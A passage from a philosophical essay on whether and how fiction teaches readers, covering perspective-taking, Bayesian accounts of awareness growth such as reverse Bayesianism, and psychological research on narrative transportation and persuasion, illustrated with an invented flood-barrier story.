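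Amy Kind is more hopeful. She regards imagining as a skill that fiction can help people develop, and argues that people can imagine an unfamiliar experience by combining parts of familiar ones, as when someone works out the taste of a new fruit from strawberries and bananas. Bailey thinks this works for fruit but fails when the parts conflict, as elegance and shoving do.

Bailey takes two replies from an essay by the novelist Zadie Smith. The first is that people's sensibilities are often more alike than they suppose. In *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Harriet Beecher Stowe asks mothers reading the book how fast they could walk if a trader were about to take their own child. The second is that nobody has only one sensibility. A bold person who has just met a threatening stranger starts to hear every creak in the house, and a novel can shift a reader's attention similarly. In *Madame Bovary*, Flaubert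 lingers on the silver, flowers and truffles at the ball until the reader begins to see them as Emma does. Both replies seem right, though Stowe's method may lead readers to attribute their own feelings to people who don't have them.

On McGregor's account, readers can learn from a story what an experience is like without sharing the story's assumptions, if they are able and willing to suspend their own. Leni Riefenstahl's propaganda film *Triumph of the Will* presents Hitler as a saviour. Viewers who refuse to respond as the film invites them to can still learn that many Germans admired him, but not what it was like to admire him. To learn what it was like, they don't have to become Nazis, but they do have to put aside their contempt for a while. McGregor says the same of a member of the Ku Klux Klan who reads *Invisible Man*.

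Readers who suspend their existing beliefs lose one of the few checks they have on a story. In a 2013 post on the blog *Aesthetics for Birds*, Allan Hazlett discusses a scene in the film *Brokeback Mountain* in which Ennis hears that his lover Jack has died in an accident with a tyre and immediately pictures a gang killing him. Hazlett thinks viewers can learn from this scene that gay people in twentieth-century America lived in terror of violence, partly because the film-makers would not easily have included the scene if the idea behind it were false, and partly because a sensible viewer would not easily have accepted a false idea. If Ennis had pictured murderous aliens, viewers would not have come to believe that gay people feared aliens.

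But a viewer who was sure that such violence was rare would find the actual scene unrealistic too, and would reject something true. Readers who judge a story by their own assumptions may therefore reject what it could teach them, but if they put those assumptions aside, they may accept whatever the author has made vivid.

### Learning what to notice

Early in *Hard Times*, Thomas Gradgrind, who believes children should learn nothing but facts, asks Sissy Jupe to define a horse. She has grown up among circus horses but can't. A boy called Bitzer then defines a horse by its diet, teeth and hooves, and Gradgrind tells Sissy that she now knows what a horse is. Bitzer's definition is correct, but it leaves out nearly everything Sissy would notice about a horse.

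Martha Nussbaum thinks that novels teach us to notice more, and *Hard Times* is one of her examples. A mill owner might know his workers' wages, hours and accident rates without ever wondering what one of them thinks about on the way home. In a passage that Plumer quotes, Nussbaum says that the novel makes readers acknowledge workers as people "with complex loves and aspirations". Telling the mill owner that workers have feelings too wouldn't have the same effect, because he would agree and carry on as before. Nussbaum adds that our own experience is narrow and that we don't pay close attention to much of it. Plumer replies that suitable histories and biographies could do all this as well, and Nussbaum accepts that some can.

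Elisabeth Camp's *Two Varieties of Literary Imagination* (2009) compares the kinds of imagining that fiction and metaphor call for. A good metaphor can change which of someone's beliefs about a thing stand out, and which seem to explain the others, without changing the beliefs themselves. Camp calls a lasting tendency to organise one's thoughts in a particular way a perspective. Two managers might agree on every fact about a strike, for instance, while one sees it as a dispute about pay and the other as a response to an insult.

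Changing someone's perspective doesn't necessarily improve it. McGregor contrasts *Triumph of the Will* with Oliver Hirschbiegel's *Downfall*, which presents Hitler as a megalomaniac determined to destroy Germany along with himself. Both films direct viewers' attention with great skill, so skill can't explain why one perspective is better than the other. Harold notices a related problem with the word "knowledge". If it covers any new way of seeing things, literature obviously provides knowledge, but the claim that it does becomes fairly trivial.

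Elgin argues that an account can depart from the truth and still be answerable to the facts. In *True Enough*, Elgin (2004) calls scientists' models and idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they took up no space. Real molecules do take up space, but the law shares enough with real gases to predict how they behave at low pressure, and scientists can find out where it fails. In *Elgin on Science, Art and Understanding*, Briesen (2021) explains that Elgin makes understanding central instead of truth and knowledge, and allows it to include falsehoods. Briesen criticises her version of this theory and tries to strengthen it.

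For a factual question, likelihood ratios offer a fairly exact way to compare perspectives. A perspective is better if it makes people notice features that distinguish the cases they care about. Suppose readers of the flood story learn to look for rust. If rust is visible on 60% of the barriers that later fail and 50% of those that don't, its likelihood ratio is only 1.2. Readers of a duller story might learn to check whether the gates closed at the first attempt in the last test. If gates stick in 30% of the barriers that later fail and 3% of the others, the ratio is 10. Readers of the rust story may feel that they have learned to see barriers properly for the first time, because they now see rust everywhere. They would have to look just as carefully at barriers in good order to find out how poorly rust predicts failure.

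Readers have to do this checking outside the story, but the philosopher Peter Kivy, whose view Harold describes, regards it as part of reading. For Kivy, reading includes the time between sittings and the weeks after finishing the book, when readers test its claims against their own experience and what other people tell them. Theodore Dreiser begins *Sister Carrie* by claiming that a girl who leaves home at eighteen either falls into good hands and improves, or quickly takes on the standards of the city and gets worse. A reader who thinks over the women she knows will probably find several who did neither, but she may have looked at their lives more carefully than before while checking.

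B doesn't have to accept much of the flood story to learn from it in this way. B can think that the plot is absurd and the officials are caricatures, and still wonder whether the gates ever stick. The maintenance records would settle that, and B trusts them. The story has given B something to look for, and B can judge the result by B's own standards of evidence. A reader whose framework also ruled out the records would be much harder to reach.

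Moral perspectives are harder to compare, because no records could show how much a worker's hopes ought to count. The mill owner might imagine his workers' lives in detail and still hold that their feelings have no bearing on what he should pay them. Some philosophers, called expressivists, think moral claims express attitudes rather than beliefs about the world. Harold explains that on their view a novel could improve the mill owner's attitudes without giving him moral knowledge in the strict sense. Whether or not expressivists are right, *Hard Times* can change his mind about wages only if he already thinks other people's feelings can give him a reason to act.

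Readers who reject a story's perspective can still learn that other people hold it. Psaila (2024) argues that imaginatively engaging with another's point of view in a novel can make readers more aware of other people and help them understand the world. After finishing the flood story, B may still think the barrier is safe but may now understand why A slows to look at the hinges whenever they walk past it.

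## The view that stories widen what readers consider possible

B benefits somewhat from wondering whether the gates ever stick, even if the story gave B no more reason to think they do. People who hold the third view of stories care mainly about this kind of gain, where a story leads a reader to consider a new possibility without giving any evidence that it is true.

The argument that stories provide no evidence doesn't count against this view, because people can hold the view without treating the collapse of an invented barrier as a sign of how real barriers will behave. The author's freedom to choose the outcome is even an advantage, because an author can describe failures that have not happened, which historians cannot do. A cognitivist might fairly say that the reader has learned something about what is possible.

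New possibilities also come from outside books. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, De Canson quotes the philosopher John Earman, who mentions conversations with friends, idle speculations and dreams among their sources. De Canson regards awareness growth, or becoming aware of new possibilities, as "a crucial aspect of epistemic thriving", but philosophers and economists have found it hard to work out how someone's probabilities should change when it happens.

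### Why Bayesian updating needs the full list

The standard Bayesian rule for learning is conditionalisation. Someone who learns that E is true should change their probability for any claim X to

new P(X) = old P(X and E) ÷ old P(E)

Every term on the right side of the rule is a probability that the person already had. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, point out that the rule therefore applies only when someone learns that a claim they had already considered is true. Becoming aware of a new possibility instead changes the list of possibilities the person considers.

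Suppose a reader, D, asks what the cause will be if the flood barrier fails, and can think only of a storm surge or neglect. D's probabilities for these two causes have to add up to 1, which leaves a probability of zero for a software fault that stops the gates from closing, even though D has never judged such a fault to be impossible. Evidence can't correct this, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever likelihood ratio D multiplies them by.

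D can't prepare for the new possibility either. People can decide in January what they will conclude from a bad inspection report in March. But *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (Pettigrew, 2022) explains that nobody can decide in advance how to respond to a particular new possibility, because anyone who thinks about it is already aware of it.

### Refinement and expansion

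Steele and Stefánsson describe two ways for a list of possibilities to grow, using the example of someone who wonders what film the local cinema is showing. It could be in French or German, and it could be a thriller or a comedy, which makes four combinations. Refinement divides possibilities already on the list, as when the filmgoer realises that the language might be easy or difficult, and each combination splits in two. Expansion adds possibilities that the list had left out, as when the filmgoer realises that the film might be a drama, and French drama and German drama join the original four.

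A flood story could refine D's list by leading D to divide neglect into rusty hinges and untested gates. A story about a software fault would normally expand the list. But D might count a software fault as a kind of neglect, because somebody should have tested the program. The story would then refine the list, and the fault's probability would have to come out of the probability D gave to neglect. D therefore has to decide how the new possibility relates to the old ones before reassigning any probability.

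### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed the best-known rule for these cases. When awareness grows, the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities stay fixed:

new P(X) ÷ new P(Y) = old P(X) ÷ old P(Y)

The name "reverse Bayesianism" makes sense if we compare the rule with ordinary updating. In ordinary updating, when a detective clears one of three suspects, the probabilities of the other two go up but keep the same ratio. Under reverse Bayesianism, when a detective with two suspects discovers a third, the probabilities of the original two go down but keep the same ratio.

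Suppose that another reader, C, has also thought about what would cause a failure. C gives a storm surge 0.6, neglect 0.3, and a catch-all for causes C has not thought of 0.1. C and D both read a story in which a software fault leaves the gates open, and both decide to give that possibility 0.04.

| Cause, if the barrier fails | C before | C after | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm surge | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.64 |
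| Neglect | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.32 |
| Software fault | not listed | 0.04 | not listed | 0.04 |
| Something else | 0.1 | 0.06 | not listed | not listed |

C can take the 0.04 from the catch-all and leave the other two figures unchanged. D has no catch-all, so has to multiply both old figures by 0.96 to make room. Both readers still think a storm surge is twice as likely as neglect.

The rule seems reasonable here, because learning that software can fail doesn't obviously tell anyone whether surges are more common than neglect.

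### The other tenant and the other tails

In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) shows that reverse Bayesianism can give badly wrong results. In her first example, a guest in Bob's flat hears someone singing in the shower. The guest knows that Bob is a tenant and that his landlord lives there too, and gives each a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, so the probability that a tenant is singing is also 0.5. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be another tenant. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" were equally probable before, so the rule requires them to stay equally probable. That leaves a probability of zero that the other tenant is singing.

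The guest should be able to give the other tenant some probability. It seems sensible to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and let the probability of a tenant rise. If the guest thought all three people equally likely, that probability would go from 1/2 to 2/3.

Mahtani's second example is about a fair ten-pence coin. Someone who thinks every such coin has a lion on the tails side assigns a probability of 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to the lion. They then become aware that some of these coins have Stonehenge there instead. Heads and tails should both stay at 0.5, since it would be absurd to conclude that the coin is now more likely to land tails. Stonehenge's probability should come only from the lion's.

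The two examples have the same form and the same starting probabilities, but the right answers differ. In the flat example, the ratio between the probabilities for the landlord and Bob should stay the same, but the ratio between those for the landlord and "a tenant" should change. In the coin example, the ratio between heads and tails should stay the same, but the ratio between heads and the lion should change. Mahtani therefore doubts that any formal restriction on the rule could produce the right result in both.

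The same problem arises when B wonders whether a new way for the barrier to fail, such as a software fault, makes failure more likely overall. B may have taken the 1% figure from the record of similar barriers, which includes failures from every cause. If so, the software fault is like Stonehenge, because the 1% already includes it. But B may instead have reached 1% by adding the chance of a surge to the chance of neglect. The fault is then like the other tenant, and its chance must be added to the total. If B thinks the fault is half as likely as the two old causes combined, the total should rise to about 1.5%, even though B has learned nothing about the real barrier.

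Mahtani thinks the rule leaves out people's attitudes towards possibilities they have not consciously considered. A first-time visitor to a crowded shared house and an old friend of Bob's might both fail to think of another tenant. If the singer then shouted that he lived there too, the visitor would be mildly surprised, but the friend would be astonished. Mahtani argues that the difference must come from attitudes they already had, and that such attitudes help determine how their probabilities should change. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead concludes from her examples that philosophers need an account of how the list itself changes before they can give a rule for extending beliefs to cover it.

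### New possibilities that bear on old ones

The examples Steele and Stefánsson give against reverse Bayesianism are closer to what happens in many stories. Suppose you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, going into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. Because this offers an innocent explanation of what you saw, an affair should now seem less likely compared with the possibility that they are just good friends. The suggestion has changed the ratio between the probabilities of two possibilities you were already aware of.

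Steele and Stefánsson also give an example from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists had never considered Einstein's special theory of relativity. Once they did, they changed how confident they were that the measured speed of light would be the same however fast the observer was moving, relative to how confident they were that it would vary.

Refinement can also change the old probability ratios. Suppose the filmgoer thinks the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, and then realizes that a film's language can be easy or difficult. Easy language seems more likely, and the filmgoer associates it with thrillers, so a thriller becomes more probable relative to a comedy. One could object that the filmgoer should have worked this out already, but Steele and Stefánsson reply that the inference was not available until the filmgoer thought of language as easy or difficult.

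A software fault could affect D's list in the same way. Perhaps D gave neglect a probability of 1/3 partly because the gates failed to close in a test last spring. A software fault would explain that failure just as well, so D has a reason to take most of the probability for a fault from neglect. D might rationally end up with 0.66 for a surge, 0.30 for neglect and 0.04 for a fault, which breaks the two-to-one ratio. Karni later worked with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) on a more general version of the original rule, in which a discovery can also rule out some of the old possibilities.

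A defender of reverse Bayesianism could say that in these examples the list first grows while the ratios stay the same, and then the person learns something that changes the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson call this move ad hoc, since nothing happens to the person that could count as the second piece of learning. They conclude that reverse Bayesianism is useful when the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare, but that it isn't a general requirement of rationality. This seems right, and it means readers can't apply the rule to a story until they have asked whether the new possibility explains anything they already knew.

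### Whether to reserve something for the unknown

C could absorb the software fault more easily than D because C had a catch-all, but many philosophers distrust catch-alls. Wesley Salmon, whom de Canson quotes, complained of the "utter intractability" of assigning one a probability. C can estimate how often surges occur, but it is hard to see how anyone could estimate how often "something I have not thought of" occurs. Steele and Stefánsson add that C would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities to define what remains after removing the familiar ones, and C has no such grasp.

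De Canson replies that people can know useful things about a catch-all without being able to list what is in it. Someone who receives a wrapped book may have thought only of novels and poetry, but if the giver loves experimental literature, the book is quite likely to be something else. A physicist who knows how many successful theories later proved false has reason to expect that the true theory is one nobody has formulated yet. Estimates can also be hard when the options are familiar. A person with no training in physics may have heard of two rival theories and have no idea how to compare them.

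For de Canson, this also removes the need for a separate account of expansion. If the person with the wrapped book learns about short stories, "something else" splits into short stories and whatever else remains. All awareness growth is then refinement, in which the person gets better at telling possibilities apart. De Canson accepts that this doesn't describe someone who is convinced that every book is a novel or a poetry collection, but attributes this failure to a more general weakness of Bayesian theory, which assumes that people never make mistakes about what is necessarily true.

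I would side with de Canson on the practical question, at least for flood barriers.

If inquiries into twenty past failures had found two causes that nobody had listed beforehand, C's 0.1 would be a sensible figure. A betting argument that Pettigrew traces to Abner Shimony shows why D's position is much harder to defend. D gives a surge a probability of 2/3 and neglect 1/3, so D should be willing to pay £2 for a bet that returns £3 if a surge causes the failure, and £1 for a bet that returns £3 if neglect does. Both bets are off if the barrier holds. D cannot profit from this pair of bets, because D only gets the £3 back if a surge or neglect is the cause, and loses it if the cause is anything else.

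D also repeats the mistake by adding the software fault and then treating the list as complete. Having missed one possibility, D has reason to suspect others, including some that appear in no story. D would do better to adopt C's final figures, which also keep surge and neglect at two to one.

### How much the new possibility deserves

Neither reader has a reason yet to choose 0.04. D could have given the software fault 0.4 and reduced the old figures to 0.4 and 0.2, which would also have satisfied reverse Bayesianism.

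Pettigrew looks for a stricter rule by adapting six arguments for conditionalisation to awareness growth. All six support the same rule for new evidence, but they give different results for new possibilities. Some allow any response. Others restrict how people may plan to respond, but put no real limit on how they do respond. The strictest require people to keep their old probabilities when a possibility splits, but even these put no limits on an expansion, and none of the six determines what probability a new possibility should get.

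Pettigrew suggests that people can sometimes start again by asking what probabilities they would have chosen at the outset if they had known about the new possibility, and then taking account of everything they have learned since. In his example, someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics gives 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. On learning that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, this person might reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, which raises the probability that Jan is some kind of liberal from 1/3 to 1/2.

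Starting again in this way gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on how someone draws the categories. Pettigrew remarks that getting one's own position accepted as a main category can be politically astute. A novelist could gain a similar advantage without trying. If D divided probability equally among a surge, neglect and a software fault, the software fault would get 1/3. If the story had distinguished three kinds of software fault and D had counted each separately, software faults would get 3/5 in total. Equal division makes sense only for people who know almost nothing about the question, and most readers can find out something about how often control systems fail.

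The share therefore has to come mostly from outside the story, unless the reader has reason to think the author knew something. Mahtani's work suggests that readers can consult what they already believe by imagining they heard on the news that a software fault had flooded the city, and asking how surprised they would be. But imagining an outcome can make it seem more probable, so the hour after a gripping story is a bad time to try this.

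Authors' preference for entertaining outcomes can also distort the list. Few novelists would make a barrier fail because its foundations sink by a few millimetres a year. The catch-all has to cover dull causes like this that nobody has written about. If C gave a probability of 0.04 to the cause of failure in every flood story, two stories would use up most of the catch-all and a third would need more than was left. C's list would be longer, but it would reflect what makes a good plot.

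Even so, adding a possibility can matter a lot when evidence arrives later. Suppose an inspection finds that the control system crashed twice last winter, and that such crashes are ten times as probable if software will cause a failure as if something else will. C's probability for a software fault rises from 0.04 to about 0.29. A more doubtful reader who started at 0.0001 rises to about 0.001, and further findings could raise that much higher. A reader who has never considered software as a cause would see the crashes as only a minor computer problem. Readers who disagree about how likely the fault is can therefore benefit from the same story if they later look at the same records and agree on how to read them.

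### Readers who had already dismissed the possibility

Much of this benefit disappears if the reader has thought of the possibility before. Suppose B considered a software fault years ago and judged it extremely unlikely. The story then adds no new possibility for B. It might lead B to reconsider how likely the fault is, but Mahtani notes that thinking consciously about something can make people either more or less convinced of it.

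The answer is less clear if B had stopped thinking about software altogether. According to Mahtani, the philosopher Richard Bradley, who supports reverse Bayesianism, counts people as unaware of a possibility they have deliberately excluded from consideration. On his definition, a story that made B consider software again would widen B's awareness. Mahtani thinks people in B's position usually have an attitude towards the possibility all along, which would make the story closer to a reminder. The reminder might still be useful, since B may have excluded software only to keep the problem simple and then forgotten doing so.

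B may also have dismissed the possibility for a reason that doesn't cover everything in the story. In the working-paper version of *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø distinguish new acts and consequences from new links between familiar ones. Discovering a new link can lead someone to reconsider an event they had given no chance of happening. B might know that software crashes but have ruled it out as a cause of flooding because the crew can close the gates by hand. If the fault in the story also locks the hand controls, B has learned of a way a crash could cause a flood despite that safeguard. B can then ask the crew whether the hand controls are independent of the computer.

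A story is much less likely to help if B dismissed the possibility because of B's framework, for instance because B believes that competent officials would catch any such fault in time. The story would again need conscientious officials, and a fault that appears only when parts they had tested separately run together. The author would have to find out why B dismissed the possibility before writing that story.

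## Whether absorption in a story weakens scrutiny

All three views leave readers with some checking to do, and many psychologists suspect that people do less of it when they are absorbed in a story. If so, readers may give the least scrutiny to the stories that affect them most.

### From a metaphor to a questionnaire

In 1993 the psychologist Richard Gerrig compared a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses touch with parts of it, and returns "somewhat changed by the journey". Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, turned this metaphor into a theory they could test. They thought that an absorbed reader might overlook both the room around them and facts that contradict the story.

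To measure absorption, they wrote a scale of 15 statements, which readers rate from 1 to 7, giving a total between 15 and 105. Eleven are general, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", and four ask how vividly the reader pictured particular characters or things in the story. To check the scale, they took a story about a little girl murdered in a shopping mall and rewrote it so that she gets the giggles when a clown blows bubbles. In a test with 38 students, the original story scored about 74 and the rewritten one about 62.

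Someone who already thinks malls are dangerous will probably agree with the scale's statement that the events are relevant to their everyday life, and someone whom the story has just persuaded may agree with the statement that the events have changed their life. To that extent, the scale measures some of the agreement that absorption is supposed to explain.

The leading theories of persuasion at the time said that people either think hard about a message's arguments, which psychologists call elaboration, or rely on shortcuts such as the speaker's apparent expertise. Green and Brock argued that absorption is neither. Someone who elaborates on an editorial about the flood barrier compares it with the last inspection report and the mayor's promises, while someone absorbed in the flood story concentrates on the water coming down the street. In line with this distinction, students who said they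 enjoyed thinking were hardly more absorbed than the rest (a correlation of 0.09, not significant). But this is only weak support, because people who enjoy thinking don't necessarily think critically about the story in front of them.

In the theory, absorption can change beliefs in three ways. Absorbed readers may do less counterarguing, which means raising objections to a message while taking it in. They may experience the story somewhat like real events, and direct experience strongly influences attitudes. They may also grow attached to the characters and give more weight to what those characters believe. Only reduced counterarguing directly involves weaker scrutiny. Here Green and Brock drew on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people believe what they read by default and must make an effort to disbelieve it. Absorbed readers may be unwilling or unable to make that effort.

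### Green and Brock's experiments

In Experiment 1, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a girl called Katie to death. They then answered questions about violence, psychiatric patients and whether the world is just. Green and Brock divided them into a more absorbed and a less absorbed half. The more absorbed half judged stabbings somewhat more frequent, averaging 11.35 against 10.26 on a score that combined two questions with eight possible answers each. One asked how often someone in the United States is stabbed to death, from every ten minutes to every month, and the other asked how likely a fatal stabbing was at an Ohio mall. The difference is about one step on one of the two lists of answers. The more absorbed students also thought better of Katie and wanted tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, though the difference on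 restrictions fell just short of statistical significance.

Experiment 2 used the same story with 69 students, who received different instructions meant to control how absorbed they became. Some were told to immerse themselves like an actor preparing a role, some to pay attention, and some to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader. The instructions had no reliable effect on absorption or beliefs, and several students in the last group said they had got caught up in the story and forgotten to look for difficult words.

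Afterwards the students went back through the text and circled "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more absorbed half circled 4.13 on average and the less absorbed half 10.52. These counts are the paper's most direct evidence about scrutiny, but they don't show what the students noticed while reading, because the students did the circling after finishing the story and filling in several questionnaires. Green and Brock had also adapted the story from a true account in Sherwin Nuland's *How We Die*. Many of the passages that the less absorbed students circled may therefore have been accurate, in which case those students were more suspicious than the others without being better at finding errors. The sample was also too small to test whether finding fewer false notes explained the differences in belief.

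Experiment 3 repeated much of this with 274 students. The more absorbed half again judged violence more likely, and this time they also thought the world was less just. Yet they agreed more strongly that crime doesn't pay, perhaps because the murderer in the story gains nothing. As before, instructions to read like an actor did not change how absorbed the students were.

All three experiments compared students who happened to be more absorbed with students who were less so, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Someone who already worried about being attacked in a mall might find the story more gripping. Green and Brock addressed this with a further study of 50 students, who gave their opinions at the start of term and read the story five to nine weeks later. Their earlier opinions did not significantly predict how absorbed they became, and the more absorbed students changed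 their minds more about psychiatric patients and justice.

This makes it less likely that the absorbed students already agreed with the story before reading it. But a study of 50 people will usually miss a correlation of 0.2. The students' earlier answers to a few questions also reveal little about the many other assumptions that could make the story seem believable or absurd.

To test whether absorption causes belief change, researchers need to alter absorption. Green and Brock managed this in Experiment 4, which had 258 participants and used a gentler story, "Two Were Left". A starving boy and his dog are stranded on the ice, each resists the temptation to eat the other, and a pilot rescues them. Students who looked for difficult words as they read scored 59.0 for absorption, against 63.8 for those who read normally. They also agreed less with the story's message about loyalty and friendship,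 scoring 4.65 against 4.86 on a seven-point scale. Students who had read an unrelated story or none scored 4.50. Further analysis suggested that lower absorption partly explained the lower agreement.

So changing the way people read a story changed what they believed afterwards, though only by about a third of a standard deviation. It is less clear whether weaker scrutiny contributed to this. The students who looked for difficult words may have examined the story less than the others did, because the task took attention away from everything else, including holes in the plot. They also remembered slightly less of the story. The difference in beliefs was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for scores on a memory test, although it was when they used a different measure of comprehension. The researchers reported no counts of false notes for this experiment. Closer scrutiny also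 could not have shown most of the beliefs to be false, since they included statements such as "A person should lay down their life for their best friend".

### Fact and fiction labels

Green and Brock also told some students that their story was true and others that it was fiction. In Experiment 1, "Murder at the Mall" looked like either a newspaper report or a piece from a literary magazine. Experiment 3 added a third version that presented the murder as a doctor's dream. Across all the students in each experiment, the labels did not significantly affect absorption or beliefs.

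There were exceptions among the students who correctly remembered the label. In Experiment 1, those who thought they had read fiction gave higher estimates of violence than those who thought they had read a news report. In Experiment 2, the version labeled as true had more effect on opinions about psychiatric patients and about whether crime pays. In Experiment 3, there was a similar but not quite significant difference in opinions about psychiatric patients. These exceptions don't form a consistent pattern, and they come from analyses that leave out the roughly one-third of students in each experiment who got the label wrong or couldn't remember it.

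Experiment 4 was a better test because the students had to circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before they started reading. Of 165 students, 154 later remembered the label correctly, and it still made no difference.

More recent evidence is consistent with this. In *Narratives' Impacts on Attitudes*, 171 students each read four 600-word stories about immigration, abortion, healthcare and the death penalty. The stories were presented as either news or short fiction, with or without a warning that they took a side, such as the words "opinion editorial" in red capitals. On average, attitudes moved about 6 points towards the stories' positions on a 100-point scale, and part of the change remained two days later. Neither the fiction label nor the warning affected counterarguing or the amount of attitude change. An equivalence test ruled out a medium-sized difference between the news and fiction versions.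 The result for the warning is less informative, because the warning added little to what participants already suspected. When they later rated how much sample pages were trying to persuade, they gave pages with a warning 5.65 out of 7 and pages without one 5.32.

Giving an invented murder the same weight as a real one is a mistake only if both have too much influence. A newspaper reports a murder because it is shocking, much as the journalist in the earlier example searched 500 barriers for a failure, so one report is very weak evidence of how often people are stabbed. A careful reader would hardly change their estimate after either version. The first three experiments can't show whether the story had too much influence, because they had no comparison group that hadn't read it.

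### False facts in stories

A story can also mislead readers through remarks that have little to do with its plot. Green and Brock cite a 1991 study by Gerrig and Deborah Prentice, in which readers seemed to add false statements from a story to their beliefs about the real world, including that mental illness is contagious. This went against some earlier evidence that people store facts from stories separately from the rest of their knowledge. Green and Brock had worked with Christian Wheeler on replications of a later study by Prentice and her colleagues, and the title of their paper describes the results as "mixed corroboration".

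Van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues (2014) make a stronger claim in *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model*. Citing a 2006 paper by Marsh and Fazio, they write that absorbed readers perceive a plot as truthful even when they know the story is false.

Readers could pick up false facts without being absorbed. Someone who trusts the street plan in a realistic novel is usually right to do so, but would sometimes learn something false, even from a dull book. Many readers also don't know enough to check what a story says. If the flood story says that the gates can't close by hand, only someone who knows about flood barriers can object. To show that absorption is responsible, researchers would have to find that people accept more false statements when they are more absorbed, including statements they would otherwise have recognised as false.

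### How strong the link is

Van Laer and colleagues combined results from 76 articles to test a broader model of the causes and effects of absorption. The story factors in the model include characters readers can identify with, a plot they can picture and events that seem lifelike. The reader factors include familiarity with the subject, attention, a general tendency to become absorbed, age, education and sex. The effects include feelings, thoughts, beliefs, attitudes and intentions.

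More absorbed readers had fewer critical thoughts, but the average correlation was only −0.20, so absorption would account for about 4% of the variation between readers in how critical they were. Absorption was much more strongly correlated with emotional responses, at 0.57. Van Laer and colleagues suggest that people may still evaluate a story carefully when it matters to them personally. They didn't have enough data to test whether absorbed readers changed their minds because they had fewer critical thoughts.

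Some of these averages also depend heavily on which studies researchers include and how they classify them. The 2014 analysis gives a correlation of 0.44 between absorption and attitudes, while *Effects of Narrative Transportation on Persuasion* (Van Laer, de Ruyter and Wetzels, 2012) gives 0.11.

Comparisons of stories with other kinds of message show a similarly modest effect. Ratcliff and Sun (2020), in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, combined nine experiments and found that stories met with slightly less resistance, including counterarguing, than non-stories did (a correlation of −0.107). If one person read a story and another read a non-story, the story's reader would be less resistant about 56% of the time. In a separate set of 25 studies, people who were more engaged in a story also resisted it less (a correlation of −0.131).

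*Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* (Xu, Winett and Niederdeppe, 2021) cites a figure of −0.13 from the same review for counterarguing alone, and shows how much effects can vary around an average like this. In three studies, each with a different group of Americans, the researchers tested the same two messages in favour of public spending on childcare. One message told the story of Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find childcare they can afford. The other made the case without characters or a plot. The third study was a preregistered follow-up, so the researchers published their plan and main predictions before collecting the data. Participants rated their counterarguing and absorption on seven-point scales.

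| Participants | Counterarguing: story | Counterarguing: non-story | Absorption: story | Absorption: non-story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,747 adults | 3.05 | 2.83 | 5.07 | 5.21 |
| 297 state legislators | 3.45 | 2.93 | 4.81 | 4.82 |
| 500 online volunteers | 2.63 | 2.73 | 5.30 | 4.95 |

The first two groups counterargued significantly more with the story than with the non-story, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The researchers therefore predicted the same result for the third study, but found no significant difference. The story was less absorbing than the non-story for the first group, about equally absorbing for the legislators and more absorbing for the volunteers. The third study took place in May 2020, after the pandemic had closed many schools and childcare centres, which may have affected the responses.

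Unlike "Murder at the Mall", the story in Green and Brock's experiments, whose purpose was much harder to guess, the childcare story openly argued for a policy. Still, the study shows that putting an argument into a story doesn't reliably make people less critical of it. Xu and colleagues point out that much of the earlier research used students or online volunteers, and that their own volunteers came closest to the theory's predictions.

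Their results also raise a problem with asking people how much they counterargued. Among the legislators, counterarguing and support for the policies had a correlation of −0.88, which is so strong that the two sets of questions may have been measuring almost the same thing. People who dislike a policy may report having had many objections, whether or not they thought of them while reading.

### Two explanations for the same pattern

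The usual explanation for these findings is that readers absorbed in a story stop checking it and accept things they would otherwise have questioned. But the same correlations could arise because a plausible story is easier to become absorbed in. Readers who find few faults in it have little to interrupt them, and they agree with it afterwards because it fitted what they already believed.

The two readers of the flood story could easily produce this pattern. A, who expects officials to ignore warnings, reads straight through to chapter nine. B keeps wondering why no competent inspector has turned up, and becomes less absorbed each time. A would score higher for absorption and circle fewer false notes, but may have been judging the story all along and found nothing to object to.

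Several findings in van Laer and colleagues' review fit this second explanation. Readers were more absorbed in stories that seemed lifelike (an average correlation of 0.27) and in stories about familiar subjects (0.21). People who had agreed to donate their organs were more absorbed than others in television storylines about organ donation. In another study, people who read about a gay man visiting a college fraternity were more absorbed if they were close to someone gay or knew about fraternity life. Green and Brock's 50-student study would probably have missed correlations as small as those for lifelikeness and familiarity.

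Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, have also moved away from the idea that absorbed readers leave the real world behind. They report that attention rises and falls during a story and is more focused at suspenseful moments. In one study that tracked people's attention over time, those who were more absorbed thought more about themselves and the real world. Green and Appel think that readers may start reading critically and stop being absorbed when a story contradicts their own experience. This seems to happen to B.

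Absorbed readers may still check a story unfairly. According to Green and Appel, stories tend to bring back memories that fit them, and those memories then reinforce the message. A may remember three occasions when officials ignored a complaint and none of the many when they dealt with one promptly. A would be consulting real experience, as cognitivists recommend, but the story would have influenced which experiences came to mind.

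If absorption suspends judgement, a reader who has just finished a gripping story has reason to go back over it. If absorption comes from finding the story plausible, it shows that the story fits the reader's framework, which A already knew. Under either explanation, A learns little about the real barrier from being absorbed.

### An experiment that would separate them

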